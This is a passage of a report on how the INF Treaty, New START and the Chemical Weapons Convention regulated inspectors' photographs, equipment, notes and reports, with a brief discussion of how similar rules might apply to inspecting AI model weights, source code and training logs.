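# Photography, note-taking and inspection reports in on-site arms inspections, and what the rules would mean for AI records

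## The three treaties and what their inspectors were sent to check

In an on-site inspection, outside officials check whether a state is keeping an arms control agreement by visiting a missile base, factory or laboratory and comparing what they find with what the state has declared. Three treaties set out detailed rules for these visits: the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987, the New Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (New START) of 2010, and the Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC), which states began signing in 1993. All three give inspectors access to places that a state would otherwise keep closed, but restrict what they may photograph, write down and take home.

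In this report, the *host* is the state that receives the inspectors. The treaties use "inspected Party" or "inspected State Party" for this state. The CWC also uses the term "Host State", but there it means a state on whose territory another state has a facility subject to inspection.

The *escort* is the group of officials the host appoints to accompany the inspectors throughout their stay and act for it on site. Under the INF Treaty's Inspection Protocol, reproduced by the Federation of American Scientists, inspectors travelled at the escort's discretion except where the Protocol gave them a specific right. New START's annex on inspections, in the copy held by NTI, a US non-profit organisation, has much the same rule. The CWC restricts inspectors less. They generally have unimpeded access to the site, and the host's representatives may accompany them but must not delay or hinder them.

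### Why a host admits inspectors and then restricts their records

Most of the people who judge whether a state has kept a treaty never visit the site. The Congressional Research Service's *Monitoring and Verification in Arms Control* describes verification as the process by which one country assesses whether another is complying. Ministers, analysts and legislators make that assessment at home from what the inspectors bring back, and sometimes they then have to convince other governments. In 2019 US officials gave NATO allies classified briefings on Russian violations of the INF Treaty. Those briefings persuaded NATO to support ending the treaty, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's fact sheet *Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty* (2017, since updated). A signed count or a photograph might help to convince another government, which would give little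 weight to an inspector's memory.

Inspectors' photographs and notes can reveal more than the host wants to show. A picture that proves a launcher is empty may also show how the host guards the building or what stands in the next bay. Foreign officers with a legal right to walk through a missile base are well placed to spy on it, and the host cannot tell from watching them which details they will report as evidence and which they will pass to an intelligence service.

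Negotiators wrote the INF rules on containers so that inspectors could find out whether a banned missile was present while learning rather little about the host's legal weapons. Inspectors could examine and measure a missile covered by the treaty, but only from the outside. If the host declared that a large container held no such missile, they could weigh it or look inside. If the host declared that a launch canister held a missile the treaty did not cover, they could measure it and check it with a radiation detector, but only from the outside. They could not open a container too small to hold a banned missile.

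The CWC applies the same idea to questions. Inspectors may request only the information they need for the inspection, and the host may object that a question to plant staff is irrelevant. If the team leader insists that it is relevant, the inspectors submit it in writing and the host replies.

Under the INF Treaty and New START, each side accepted inspections of its own bases in exchange for the right to inspect the other's. This also restrained the drafters, because tighter limits on cameras protected American bases but hampered American inspectors. The trade is less direct under the CWC, where each member accepts visits from an international body on the understanding that the others do too.

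### The INF Treaty

The United States and the Soviet Union signed the INF Treaty on 8 December 1987, and it entered into force on 1 June 1988. It required both to destroy, within three years, all their ground-launched ballistic and cruise missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres, along with their launchers and support equipment, and never to have such missiles again. The U.S. State Department's *Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty (INF Treaty)* puts the total destroyed at 2,692. The last declared Soviet SS-20, the mobile missile that had prompted NATO to deploy its own missiles in Europe, was destroyed on 11 May 1991. The cover photograph of the official history, *On-Site Inspections Under the INF Treaty* (Harahan, 2019), shows the American team chief and a Soviet colonel co-signing an inspection report that month.

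INF inspectors were citizens of the inspecting side. Each government drew up lists of up to 200 names, which the other reviewed in advance. The inspectors mostly counted and measured. The two sides had exchanged data on the numbers, locations and technical characteristics of their missiles, and they updated it every six months. When a team arrived for a typical inspection, the escort gave its leader the number of missiles, missile stages, launchers and other treaty items on the site, and a diagram showing where they were. The team, usually no more than ten people, then checked whether this was accurate. They could enter any structure and look into any vehicle or container large enough to hold a treaty item, subject to the limits on containers.

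The treaty provided for several kinds of visit:

- baseline inspections in 1988, to confirm the initial data;
- elimination inspections, to confirm that missiles had gone;
- closeout inspections of bases where missile activity had ended;
- short-notice inspections of declared and formerly declared sites, up to 20 a year for three years, then 15 a year for five, then 10 a year for five more;
- continuous monitoring at the gates of one factory on each side.

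The factory monitors had the most tedious job. *How 2 Cold War Foes Implemented the INF Treaty* (Lifflander, 2012) describes how thirty Soviet inspectors moved to Utah in June 1988 to watch the Hercules plant, a maker of the American Pershing II missile. They examined every departing vehicle that was long enough to hold a banned missile. American inspectors did the equivalent at Votkinsk, near the Urals.

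Much of the detail came after the treaty was signed. A joint body, the Special Verification Commission, settled the inspection procedures in a memorandum of agreement. The U.S. State Department counted 26 meetings of the commission over 13 years and 16 amendments to the memorandum. Given that history, a drafter probably shouldn't expect to get every recording rule into the treaty text.

Inspections ended in 2001, when the 13 years of short-notice visits ran out. The ban had no end date, so the treaty stayed in force for another 18 years without inspectors. During that time, the United States accused Russia of testing and deploying a banned cruise missile, the 9M729, which Russia denied. Washington gave formal notice of withdrawal over the dispute on 2 February 2019, and the treaty lapsed on 2 August, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Russian Compliance with the Intermediate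 Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty* (2019). Inspections might not have caught the missile, since they covered only declared and formerly declared sites.

### New START

New START limited the long-range nuclear weapons of the United States and Russia. The two countries signed it on 8 April 2010 and it entered into force on 5 February 2011. The Congressional Research Service's *The New START Treaty* (2022) lists the limits for each side:

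- 1,550 deployed warheads;
- 700 deployed intercontinental missiles, submarine-launched missiles and heavy bombers;
- 800 missile launchers and heavy bombers in total, deployed or not.

Under New START, as under the INF Treaty, each side's own nationals inspected the other. *Verification of New START* (Union of Concerned Scientists, 2010) describes two types of inspection. The treaty allowed up to ten Type One inspections a year at bases for missiles, submarines and bombers, where inspectors checked the declared data and the number of warheads on deployed missiles. It also allowed up to eight Type Two inspections a year, which covered non-deployed weapons at other locations. Each missile, launcher and bomber carried a unique identifier so that inspectors could match it to its entry in the database.

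Under the earlier START I treaty of 1991, each missile counted as carrying the maximum number of warheads attributed to its type, and inspectors checked only that it carried no more. New START required the host to state the actual number on each missile, which inspectors could then check. In July 2009, the United States had over 5,900 deployed warheads under the START I counting rules, while the Pentagon put the real figure below 2,200. The Union of Concerned Scientists, arguing for New START before the Senate vote, called its system the most intrusive yet for counting warheads. Counting warheads brings a foreign officer close to the front end of a working weapon, which is more sensitive than measuring a missile's casing.

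New START inspections stopped in 2020 because of the COVID-19 pandemic, and Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022 disrupted them further (Outlook India, *Can Trump Bring China and Russia Together*, 2026). Russia suspended its participation in 2023, but the Kremlin stressed that it was not withdrawing altogether and would respect the treaty's caps (Keaten, Associated Press, 2026). New START expired on 5 February 2026, after the two sides had used the single five-year extension it allowed.

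Accounts conflict on what happened to the limits after that. In September 2025 President Putin offered to keep them for another year. On the day of expiry, Axios' *U.S. and Russia agree to observe New START nuclear pact after expiration* (2026) reported a deal to do roughly that. But Keaten wrote the next day that no caps remained on the two largest arsenals, and the Arms Control Association's *Multilateral Arms Control after New START* (2026), a notice for a briefing in March, records that President Trump declined to take up Putin's proposal. As CISAC's *What comes after New START?* (2026) describes it, the offer concerned the numerical limits, and observing those would not by itself bring inspectors back.

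The United States wants a successor to New START that includes China and covers all Russian warheads, not only the deployed strategic ones. China has consistently refused three-way talks on reductions. The Associated Press' *Trump, Xi and Putin hold rare 3-way talks on nuclear risks* (2026) puts China's arsenal at more than 600 warheads, against more than 5,000 each for the United States and Russia. According to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026), the three presidents met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026 and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks, with no timetable and no plan for arms control negotiations. New START's recording rules therefore bind no one, though they remain a model for drafters.

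### The Chemical Weapons Convention

The CWC bans the development, production, stockpiling and use of chemical weapons and requires members to destroy any they have. It took effect in April 1997 and, unlike the two missile treaties, is still in force. Nearly every state belongs to it.

Inspectors under the Chemical Weapons Convention work for the Technical Secretariat of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), an international body in The Hague. The Director-General gives each team a written mandate, which it may not exceed. A member state can refuse a proposed inspector in advance without giving a reason, but once it has received notice of an inspection, it may not try to have anyone removed from the team. These rules, and most of the others on how a visit is conducted, are in the Verification Annex of the OPCW's *Chemical Weapons Convention*.

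CWC inspectors start from declarations, as the missile inspectors did, but they check more kinds of things. A state with chemical weapons must declare the quantity of each chemical, the location of each store and a detailed inventory, including the number of munitions and the weight of chemical in each. Inspectors check those figures and later verify that the weapons are destroyed. They also visit ordinary chemical plants whose products have lawful uses, to confirm that the activity there matches the declaration. Any member may also request a *challenge inspection* of a place in another member's territory, whether or not that state has declared it.

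Measurements are not much use for telling whether a chemical plant is making a lawful product or a banned one, because the same pipes and reactors can serve either. CWC inspectors therefore have the right to take samples, to interview staff in the presence of the host's representatives, and to inspect any documents and records they consider relevant. The right to inspect records matters most for the comparison with AI. INF inspectors mainly looked at objects and made records of them, while CWC inspectors may also have to read the host's own records, some of which contain a private company's trade secrets. This helps to explain why the OPCW sorts confidential information into classification levels.

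### The stages of an inspection

Inspections under all three treaties go through roughly the same stages. The time limits below are for the INF Treaty's ordinary short visits and for CWC inspections.

1. **Arrival.** The team lands at an agreed point of entry, where the escort examines its equipment.
2. **Transfer and briefing.** The host takes the team to the site, within nine hours of the time set for naming it (INF) or 12 hours of arrival (CWC). A briefing follows, of up to one hour (INF) or three (CWC).
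3. **Inspection.** Inspectors look, count, measure and take notes, ask the escort to photograph things, and ask about anything unclear. An INF team had 24 hours, and up to eight more if the escort agreed.
4. **Report.** An INF team completed its report at the site within four hours. A CWC team hands over preliminary findings within 24 hours and prepares a final report within ten days.
5. **Departure and storage.** The team leaves with its copies, and the inspecting side decides who may read them.

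The short deadlines made the records important. An INF team had at most 32 hours to inspect, excluding the briefing beforehand and the report-writing afterwards, and anything it did not write down or have photographed in that time was hard to recover later.

### Model weights, source code and training logs

No treaty yet sends inspectors to examine AI models, though in November 2026 Trump said that he and President Xi had agreed that guardrails for AI were good, according to The Korea Times. If governments agreed to cap the computing used to train a model, or to ban some kinds of training, inspectors would probably have to turn to the developer's files. An SS-20 had a length and diameter that inspectors could measure, but a model has no outward shape that would show how it was trained, and a hall of computers looks much the same whichever model is running. *Model weights* are the numbers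 that a model learns in training, and anyone who has them and suitable software can run the model. Inspectors might need access to them to confirm that the model in use is the one the host declared. *Source code* is the human-readable instructions that programmers write to train and run the model, and it would show what the training procedure was designed to do. *Training logs* are records of a training run, such as its settings, the data used, the computing time, the error curves and the saved checkpoints (copies of the weights from partway through). To check a cap on computing, inspectors would naturally start with the logs, which should show how long the run lasted and how much hardware it used.

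## Bringing in equipment and taking photographs

An inspector who wanted to measure a missile first needed the escort's approval to bring in a tape measure. An inspector sent to read AI training logs would need the same approval for a laptop, which would be much harder to get. The three treaties set different tests for the escort's check at the point of entry and settle disagreements in different ways.

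According to Harahan, American INF teams collected their equipment in Frankfurt before flying to Moscow, or at Yokota Air Base near Tokyo if they were going to the eastern Soviet Union. They carried it to the site by hand. The two sides had negotiated the equipment list item by item, and the official history's chapter on short-notice inspections, reproduced by the Federation of American Scientists, calls the result a "low" technology approach. New START's list, in NTI's *Annex on Inspection Activities to the Protocol to the Treaty*, was only a little more advanced. Its two modern items were a digital camera and satellite receivers, and the host supplied both.

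| | INF: inspectors brought | New START: inspectors brought | New START: host supplied |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Length | Two or three tapes per inspector; the Americans also had plumb bobs and a tape for reading off diameters | Five tapes per team | Range pole, plumb bobs, two levels |
| Weight | Four portable scales | None listed | None listed |
| Photographs | Two Polaroid camera sets | None listed | One digital camera, with flash, memory card, tripod and colour printer |
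| Position | One compass per inspector | Two compasses | Two sets of satellite receivers |
| Seals | One roll or sealing device per inspector | Three rolls of tape seals and 100 unique seals | None listed |

Both treaties also provided for radiation detectors. START I, which came between them, went into even more detail about cameras. The United States Department of State's *START Treaty Annex 8 to the Inspection Protocol* lists spare batteries for the exposure meter, a lens brush and two lens filters, one ultraviolet haze and one amber. Inspectors and their hosts have less to argue about at the airport when both governments have already agreed on the specific items.

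### Examining and impounding equipment

The INF Inspection Protocol (Federation of American Scientists copy) required the escort to examine the inspectors' equipment every time it entered the country. The inspectors watched, and the escort had to finish before they left for the site. Both sides had to be satisfied that each item could not perform "functions unconnected with the inspection requirements of the Treaty". If an item failed, the host impounded it until the team went home.

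The Protocol did not cover cases where only one side was satisfied. The two governments settled that in December 1989, in the Federation of American Scientists' *Memorandum of Agreement Regarding the Implementation of the Verification Provisions*. The team leader could explain why the inspection needed the item. If the escort was still not convinced, the item went back to the inspectors' aircraft, or into the secure store if there was no aircraft. Both leaders wrote down their views, and each sent both statements to the appropriate authorities. The host could therefore keep the item out of the inspection, but the inspecting side had a written record it could use to raise the matter later.

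New START had a blunter rule, which let the host impound an item if it thought the item could do something unconnected with the inspection. The inspectors got the item back when they left, and the two governments took up any dispute in the Bilateral Consultative Commission, the treaty's joint body, or by other agreed means. A host acting in bad faith could have used this rule to withhold a legitimate instrument for the whole visit. This was less tempting because the other side could do the same in return, and most of what the inspectors carried was on a list that both governments had already accepted.

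Replacing something on the list required the host's agreement, and the procedure depended on how different the new item was:

- For an identical item, the inspecting side named the manufacturer and model, if it knew them, when it gave notice of the inspection.
- For a different item with the same purpose and characteristics, the two governments agreed through diplomatic channels before it arrived.
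- For an item with a different purpose or different characteristics, they had to reach agreement in the commission.

Drafters who expect technology to change while a treaty is in force could copy this arrangement almost unchanged. It lets a team replace a worn-out tape without negotiation but still requires negotiation for a new kind of sensor.

New START had a separate rule for inspectors' personal electronics. If the host agreed, inspectors could use their own devices in the country after an examination each time they brought them in. They could not use them at the inspection site, and the devices remained under the escort's control. The annex does not give a reason, but the rule was probably meant to prevent inspectors from making and sending records that the escort never saw. An ordinary phone can do both, since it combines a camera, a sound recorder, a GPS receiver and a radio transmitter.

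The CWC takes nearly the opposite approach to inspection equipment. Under paragraphs 27 to 30 of Part II of the *Annex on Implementation and Verification* (US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site), the Technical Secretariat draws up a list of equipment, and the member states approve it at their conference in The Hague rather than leaving it to be argued over at the airport. A host then may not stop a team from bringing in approved equipment that the Secretariat considers necessary for the inspection. The Secretariat keeps the equipment in its own custody, calibrates it, protects it against alteration and attaches documents and devices that prove it is genuine.

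The host's officials may still check equipment at the point of entry, with inspectors present, to confirm that each item is the one described and has its proofs of approval. They may exclude an item that fails either check, but they may not exclude an approved instrument because it could also be useful to a spy. The check must not affect the treaty's time limits, so the host can't shorten the inspection with a slow customs search.

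Approved equipment also has the diplomatic protection called *inviolability*, which stops the host from searching or seizing it beyond what the treaty permits. This protection does not cover equipment carried by an observer, someone the accusing state sends along on a challenge inspection. CWC inspectors may use their own approved equipment to communicate with headquarters, including in code. INF inspectors on a short visit had to telephone their embassy on a line the host provided.

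Almost any laptop that inspectors brought to read computer files would fail the INF and New START test, because a machine that can display a log can also copy it. Under the CWC's approach, governments could instead approve a particular machine and its software in advance, and the escort would then only check that the team had brought that machine.

Equipment also needs protection between visits, since a host could skew a scale or hide a microphone in a camera case. Under the INF Treaty, equipment stayed at the point of entry in a secure store that neither side could open without the other. The inspecting side secured the containers inside with its own locks and seals. New START allowed similar containers, and both sides had to be present whenever anyone opened the store.

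### How a photograph was taken

Under all three treaties, the inspectors ask for a photograph and the host's people take it. They use a *host-operated camera*, which only the host may operate for the inspectors, no matter who owns it.

Under the INF Treaty, an inspection team brought two Polaroid cameras of its own to the site, one of them a spare. The inspectors could use all their other equipment themselves, but not the cameras. When the team leader wanted a photograph, a member of the escort took it with the inspectors' camera. The Protocol called for cameras that could make duplicate instant prints. In practice, according to the official history, the escort took two photographs, one for each side. The prints were therefore separate exposures, so small differences between them would not have shown that anyone had altered one.

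Under the CWC's rule, in paragraph 48, representatives of the host or of the inspected facility take photographs at the inspectors' request, and a means of making instant prints must be available. The paragraph does not specify who provides the camera. The inspectors decide whether a picture is the one they asked for, and if it isn't, the host must take another. Neither missile treaty spelled out this right so fully. Each side keeps a copy of every photograph.

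New START had the most elaborate procedure. The host provided the camera and mounted it on a tripod, and the two sides then went through these steps:

1. The inspectors and the escort looked through the viewfinder or at the camera's screen and agreed on the view and angle.
2. The escort stood a measuring stick upright, directly against the object or building. The inspectors could record its length in the inspection report.
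3. The escort took the photograph.
4. The escort made a colour print. If this was not possible on the spot, the two sides agreed on a time and place for printing.
5. The inspectors checked that the object on the print was in focus and that the resolution was good enough.
6. The escort printed two more copies for the report.
7. The two sides labelled each copy in English and Russian, and the team leader and a member of the escort signed it.

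Before a picture was taken, the inspectors could insist on the right angle, but the escort had to agree to it, and the photograph section has no rule for a deadlock. Afterwards, they could reject a blurred print. Under the CWC, the team alone judges whether the photograph matches the request. The INF Protocol gave inspectors no express right to a second attempt, but it did require the host to photograph an object "as requested", and with an instant print the inspectors could see a bad picture while there was still time to complain.

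New START also required prints to measure at least 10 by 15 centimetres, with the object filling at least 80 percent of either the picture's width or its height. The escort set the camera level with the object and at a right angle to its long axis, in adequate light and against a contrasting background. Some of these rules are good practice for measuring from photographs. A camera at an angle makes a missile look shorter than it is, and a measuring stick placed some distance in front of the object makes the object look too small. The 80 percent rule also helps the host, because it leaves less room in the picture for whatever is behind the object.

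### What inspectors could ask to have photographed

The right to have a photograph taken is of little use if the host can decide that the subject does not qualify. Although the treaties provide for similar cameras, they differ on whether the host has this power.

New START's photography procedure covered an object or building about which "a question or ambiguity has arisen". An *ambiguity* here means a question about an object or building that the escort's explanation has not settled during the inspection. Inspectors who had no question about a launcher had no right under this procedure to a photograph of it, so if everything on a base matched its declaration, the team could leave without any photographs.

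Under a similar rule in the INF Protocol, the host had to photograph an object or building on request if the escort's explanation did not settle a question about it. But a separate paragraph stated that the escort would take photographs "of the inspected facilities" when inspectors asked, and did not mention unresolved questions. Read literally, this let inspectors request photographs of things that were exactly as declared.

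It is less clear how far they used the wider INF wording. The official history describes the Polaroids as a way of documenting ambiguities, and notes that nobody formally defined "ambiguity". An inspector might query a building that did not fit its description in the treaty documents, or how the host had destroyed part of a launcher. The photographs then went home with the report, and officials in each capital decided whether to raise the matter in the Special Verification Commission; otherwise it stayed in the report. The wider wording may therefore have made less practical difference than the text suggests.

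The CWC has both kinds of right too. Paragraph 48 does not limit photographs to unresolved questions, and paragraph 51 requires the host to have a disputed object or building photographed if the inspectors ask. If the question remains open, the inspectors must also notify the Secretariat immediately.

Tying photographs to a question reduces what a spy can collect, because inspectors must give a reason for every request, and the escort can try to answer it. It also limits honest inspectors, because analysts at home sometimes notice a problem that nobody noticed on site and have no picture to check. New START partly made up for this with *exhibitions*, at which a host displayed a type of weapon so that the other side could learn to recognise it. The host photographed the features that distinguished a nuclear-armed version from a non-nuclear one, and the prints had to be larger, at least 18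 by 24 centimetres. The annex required heavy bombers to be shown from the front right at 30 to 45 degrees, and mobile launchers both with and without a missile. Inspectors therefore had reference pictures to compare with what they saw later, even if they could not photograph every launcher they passed.

### Inspectors with their own cameras: the CFE Treaty

Inspectors can also operate the cameras themselves instead of leaving this to the host, as they did under the Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe (CFE). The treaty, which NATO and Warsaw Pact members signed in 1990, limited tanks, artillery, combat aircraft and other conventional weapons. Inspectors could bring video and still cameras, binoculars, night vision devices, dictaphones and laptops, and they took photographs and video to record the weapons the treaty limited. They had to tell the escort beforehand whether they planned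 to do so, and the escort had to cooperate.

The host protected its secrets by restricting places instead. The escort could designate any equipment, structure or location as a *sensitive point* (a term defined in the Federation of American Scientists' *Protocol on Inspection*), and nobody could photograph it without the escort's approval. Inspectors also generally needed approval to photograph inside buildings, except for certain storage sites holding treaty weapons. In return, the host was supposed to minimize the number and extent of sensitive points.

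CFE still cameras had to use either 35-millimetre film or instant film. An inspector using 35-millimetre film could leave with an undeveloped roll, so the host might never see the pictures. The INF rules prevented this. Hosts could accept it more easily under the CFE Treaty, probably because a photograph of a tank in a vehicle park reveals less than one of the front end of a nuclear missile. A list of protected places also works better when the secrets are in particular places than when the object being photographed is itself the secret.

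### The X-ray machine at Votkinsk

The INF Treaty made one large exception to its rule against inspectors operating cameras. Its permanent monitors at the plant gates could install their own surveillance and imaging systems outside the perimeter, and the host was not allowed to interfere with them. In June 1989 the Americans at Votkinsk had 28 television cameras and an infrared scanner for measuring vehicles, according to the Los Angeles Times (1989). The Soviet monitors in Utah had four cameras and a long pole with black and white stripes.

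The Americans needed more because Votkinsk had assembled two missiles that were hard to tell apart from outside a railcar, the banned SS-20 and the legal SS-25. Soviet negotiators had themselves proposed that American inspectors operate approved sensors and imaging devices there, according to another chapter of the official history in the Federation of American Scientists collection. The result was CargoScan, an X-ray system that scanned missile railcars as a cable pulled them through a special building. The treaty allowed a legal missile to have one stage that looked like a stage of a banned missile, but not two, so CargoScan measured the length and diameter of the second stage, according to the Federation of American Scientists' chapter on the system.

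The December 1989 memorandum authorised CargoScan and set out how to install it. American experts declared it ready in January. But in late February, Soviet officials objected to the storage of data on magnetic tape, the arrangements for operating the machine jointly and the X-ray safety procedures. The American site commander, Lieutenant Colonel Roy Peterson, replied that the treaty and memorandum already covered all of this, but the Soviets disagreed.

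The Federation of American Scientists reproduces the history's account of what followed. On 1 March a railcar carrying a missile came out of the plant. Peterson's team measured it by hand and asked to scan it, and the Soviets refused. Both sides agreed to leave the railcar in a building inside the American compound, where the inspectors watched it for eight days while the two governments argued. On the evening of 9 March, plant officials announced that the railcar was leaving and that others would follow without a scan. Peterson protested that they were denying the United States a treaty right. He had photographs taken and asked the Soviets to open the missile's canister, which the Protocol allowed up to eight times a year. The Soviets opened it. Two more railcars left that day after only a manual inspection.

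Secretary of State James Baker complained to the Soviet foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze. The Los Angeles Times (1990) called the quarrel "a narrow technical dispute", but reported that Baker's complaint was believed to be the highest-level one ever made about the INF Treaty. The administration feared that opponents of the next arms treaties would use the dispute to argue against them. Experts from both countries spent five days at the plant and agreed on changes that met the Soviet concerns without reducing what CargoScan could do under the memorandum. CargoScan was working by the end of March. Lifflander (2015) describes the episode as a rare low point in carrying out the treaty.

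The official history does not explain the objection to tape, but the Soviet Union probably worried that the Americans could keep the X-ray image of a railcar and study it for as long as they liked. The inspectors needed only two dimensions of one missile stage. The image might contain much more than that, and the missile inside was usually a legal one that the Soviet Union was about to deploy. The opened canister also shows why a drafter should provide a second way of checking. When the machine was unavailable, the inspectors could still look inside one missile canister, although the two other railcars left without a full check.

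### From instant film to memory cards

Instant film suited both sides because the pictures developed on the spot. The host saw every picture before it left the site and had its own print to study, and the inspectors knew at once whether a picture was usable. Neither side had to send film to a laboratory, where someone might swap it or make extra copies. The number of pictures was also easy to control, since each one used up a sheet of film. Instant film records fine detail poorly, which is almost an advantage for the host.

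A digital camera loses several of these benefits. Its memory card can hold thousands of pictures, some of which may survive deletion. A file may include the time and location of the picture, and a copy is as good as the original. The file also contains more detail than a print. A 10-by-15-centimetre print at 300 dots per inch, a common standard for photographs, has about 2.1 million dots. New START required a camera with at least 10 megapixels, so the file could hold nearly five times as much detail as the smallest permitted print. Someone who took the file home could enlarge part of the picture and might see details that were not visible in the print.

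New START dealt with this by making the printed photograph the record. The host supplied the camera and memory card, and the procedure ended with signed prints. The annex's photograph section doesn't give the inspectors a right to the digital file or require the host to erase it. On a plain reading, the host kept a more detailed version of the evidence than the inspectors did. This could matter in a later dispute if the host produced an enlargement and the other side had no original to compare it with. It may have seemed harmless because the host could photograph its own launcher at any time.

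The CWC still calls for instant prints, which suits the film cameras of its time. A small camera with a portable printer could presumably meet the requirement, but paragraph 48 gives each side a copy of every "photograph" without specifying whether that means the print or the file. Anyone drafting new rules should state which they mean.

### Trusting equipment from the other side

If inspectors supply the camera, the host has to worry that it might also contain a radio or a sensor that records something besides light. Having the host supply the camera solved that problem but created another. Under the INF rules, the host examined the inspectors' camera at the airport, and the escort operated it and could watch the rest of the equipment in use. This left a smaller risk for the inspectors, that the escort could damage the camera or tamper with it. The second Polaroid was at least useful if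 the first one stopped working.

If the host supplies the photographic equipment, the inspectors have to worry that it will leave out details. The camera's software could blur something, the printer could be set to a low quality, or the equipment could fail just when an inspector finds something of interest. New START made the host responsible for keeping every set in working order. It also required the camera and printer to be commercially available models, so the inspecting side could buy the same ones and learn how they normally behaved, although this doesn't prove that the host hasn't altered its own set.

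The better safeguard was that the inspector could compare the print with the object on the spot and notice if a hatch was missing from the picture. The signed copies then made later changes harder, since each side could compare its print with the other's. But the inspector's check could catch only what the team knew to look for. A host could alter a small marking in the picture that meant nothing to the team but would have interested an analyst at home, and the team leader might sign the print without noticing.

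New START's satellite receivers posed a simpler version of the same problem. Inspectors used them to confirm the coordinates of missile silos, and the host supplied the receivers and chose the navigation system. If inspectors had brought their own, they could have recorded positions all over a base, which is presumably why the annex prohibited using the receivers for anything other than confirming the silo coordinates. But the host could have set the receivers it supplied to give false positions. The two governments exchanged coordinates for each point of entry within 30 days of the treaty's start, which would let a team test a receiver at a known location before relying on it elsewhere.

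Each set of radiation detectors also included a small neutron source for testing them, which emitted about 3,000 neutrons a second and which the inspecting side had calibrated in advance. If a detector gave the wrong count next to the source, it was faulty or someone had interfered with it. For the Russian detectors, the annex also limited the software to searching for neutrons above the background level or counting them for a set time. These functions were narrow enough for both sides to describe completely, unlike those of a general-purpose computer.

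The CWC relies more on the Secretariat, which keeps the equipment and certifies it for everyone. A host that doubts an inspectors' instrument can check its seals and documents, but it must still trust the organisation that issued them. The treaty also lets inspectors ask to use the host's equipment when they need something they did not bring, and the host must help as far as it can. The Secretariat has not calibrated the host's equipment or protected it against alteration, so a careful team would want to test it on a known sample first.

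## Taking notes, recording measurements and copying documents

The three treaties have detailed rules for cameras but almost none for inspectors' notebooks. The INF Protocol let a team bring "such documents as needed to conduct the inspection" but did not specify whether inspectors could write in them. The equipment lists in New START's *Annex on Inspection Activities* include pocket calculators, spare batteries and an inspection suitcase, but no notebook. Part II of the CWC's Verification Annex, on the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site, has no rule on notes either. Inspectors must have taken notes anyway, because they had so little time to write the report at the end.

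Rules on other subjects determined how inspectors took notes and who could read them. New START barred inspectors from using their own electronics at the site, so in practice they took notes on paper. Diplomatic law kept the host from reading those notes. Rules on access and conversation protected the host by limiting what inspectors could learn.

### Papers the host may not read

Article 30 of the 1961 Vienna Convention on Diplomatic Relations makes a diplomat's papers and correspondence inviolable. The INF Protocol gave inspectors' papers the same protection, and START I and New START kept the rule. The CWC also cites Article 30, but adds the words "including records".

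Part II does not define "records", but the word probably covers an instrument's printout or a computer file, which a host might otherwise claim is not a "paper". CWC inspectors also have the right to communicate in code, which protects the contents of their notes when they pass them on. An INF inspector who read his notes to the embassy over the host's telephone line had to assume that someone was listening.

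The CWC also protects the rooms where the team works and sleeps, and the team's papers remain protected while it travels home through other member states. The INF Treaty protected the living quarters and offices only of the permanent monitors at the factory gates. Inspectors on short visits had inviolable papers but unprotected rooms, so it was presumably safer for them to carry their notebooks than to leave them in their rooms.

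The host therefore has to let a foreign officer leave with a notebook that may contain a count of missiles, a sketch of the guard posts, or both. If the host suspects abuse, the treaties give it remedies against the inspector but no right to see the notes:

- **INF:** If the host determined that an inspector had broken the rules, the inspecting side had to strike that person from its list and, if the inspector was still in the country, remove him immediately.
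- **New START:** The inspecting side had to recall an inspector promptly after a similar complaint. For lesser breaches, the escort could put a statement in the inspection report, and the team leader could reply. Inspectors could complain about the escort in the same way.
- **CWC:** A member can object to an inspector at any time, but the objection takes effect only after 30 days, too late for a team already on its way. If the member thinks the team has abused its privileges, it consults the Director-General, and the two try to prevent a repetition.

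The information may already have left the country by the time any of these remedies takes effect, so a host that wants to keep something out of an inspector's notes has to keep the inspector from seeing or hearing it.

### Conversations with the escort present

Under the INF Treaty, inspectors who wanted something explained had to ask the escort. The CWC has the same rule for clarifications, though its inspectors can also interview staff in front of the host's representatives. The host can refuse an interview or an answer, but the team may then record the refusal, and any explanation, in the part of its report on the host's cooperation, which the Director-General reads.

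These arrangements protect secrets but weaken verification somewhat. Under the CWC, the host's representatives may observe all of the team's verification work, so inspectors have no right to a private conversation. A technician who knows that a plant has made something illegal is unlikely to mention it in front of government officials. Drafters who wanted to encourage staff to disclose such things would need to create a separate channel, because none of the three treaties' inspection rules provides one.

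### Covers over warheads

New START had to let inspectors count the warheads on a missile without learning much about them. The *Annex on Inspection Activities* did this mainly with covers. The warheads sit on the missile's *front section*, under a protective shroud. The host could open it at the launcher, in a vehicle or at a site set aside for the purpose. At such a site, the procedure was roughly as follows:

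1. The escort showed the inspectors the covers before placing them on the front section. They could measure a hard cover, but could only look at a soft one, which the escort held up to show its general shape.
2. The inspectors checked that the room did not already contain warheads or another front section.
3. The host removed the shroud and fitted the covers out of the inspectors' sight. The inspectors watched the exits or sealed them.
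4. Each inspector could look at the covered warheads for up to 15 minutes, from a spot that the escort chose no more than five metres away.
5. The inspectors checked the room again, including the space under the shroud, for any warheads that the host had taken off the missile.

By the end of this procedure, the inspector could record little more than the number of warheads. The covers hid the warheads' surfaces and, to varying degrees, their shape, but the annex required that they not hamper the count. Measuring a hard cover beforehand probably helped inspectors judge whether it could hide two warheads. The checks before and after the viewing mattered just as much, because the host did the delicate work out of the inspectors' sight and could otherwise have removed a warhead before the count.

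A front section may also carry objects that are not warheads. The *Article-by-Article Analysis of New START Treaty Documents*, an official American commentary prepared for the Senate, gives as examples inert ballast and *penetration aids*, which help warheads get past missile defences. The escort had to demonstrate to the inspectors' satisfaction that such an object was not nuclear, and could use a neutron detector. If the escort used one, the inspection report included a diagram of the object with its approximate dimensions, which inspectors had to judge by eye. This rule is the closest the annex comes to regulating note-taking, since it limited how precisely inspectors could record something in plain view.

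For bombers, the host could put soft covers over the weapons, and inspectors again had up to 15 minutes each. According to the *Article-by-Article Analysis of New START Treaty Documents*, neither country kept nuclear weapons loaded on its bombers from day to day, so the treaty counted each deployed bomber as one warhead. An inspector would therefore normally have found no weapons to count and could correctly write "zero", even though the bomber counted as one warhead under the treaty.

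### Uncovering an object in stages

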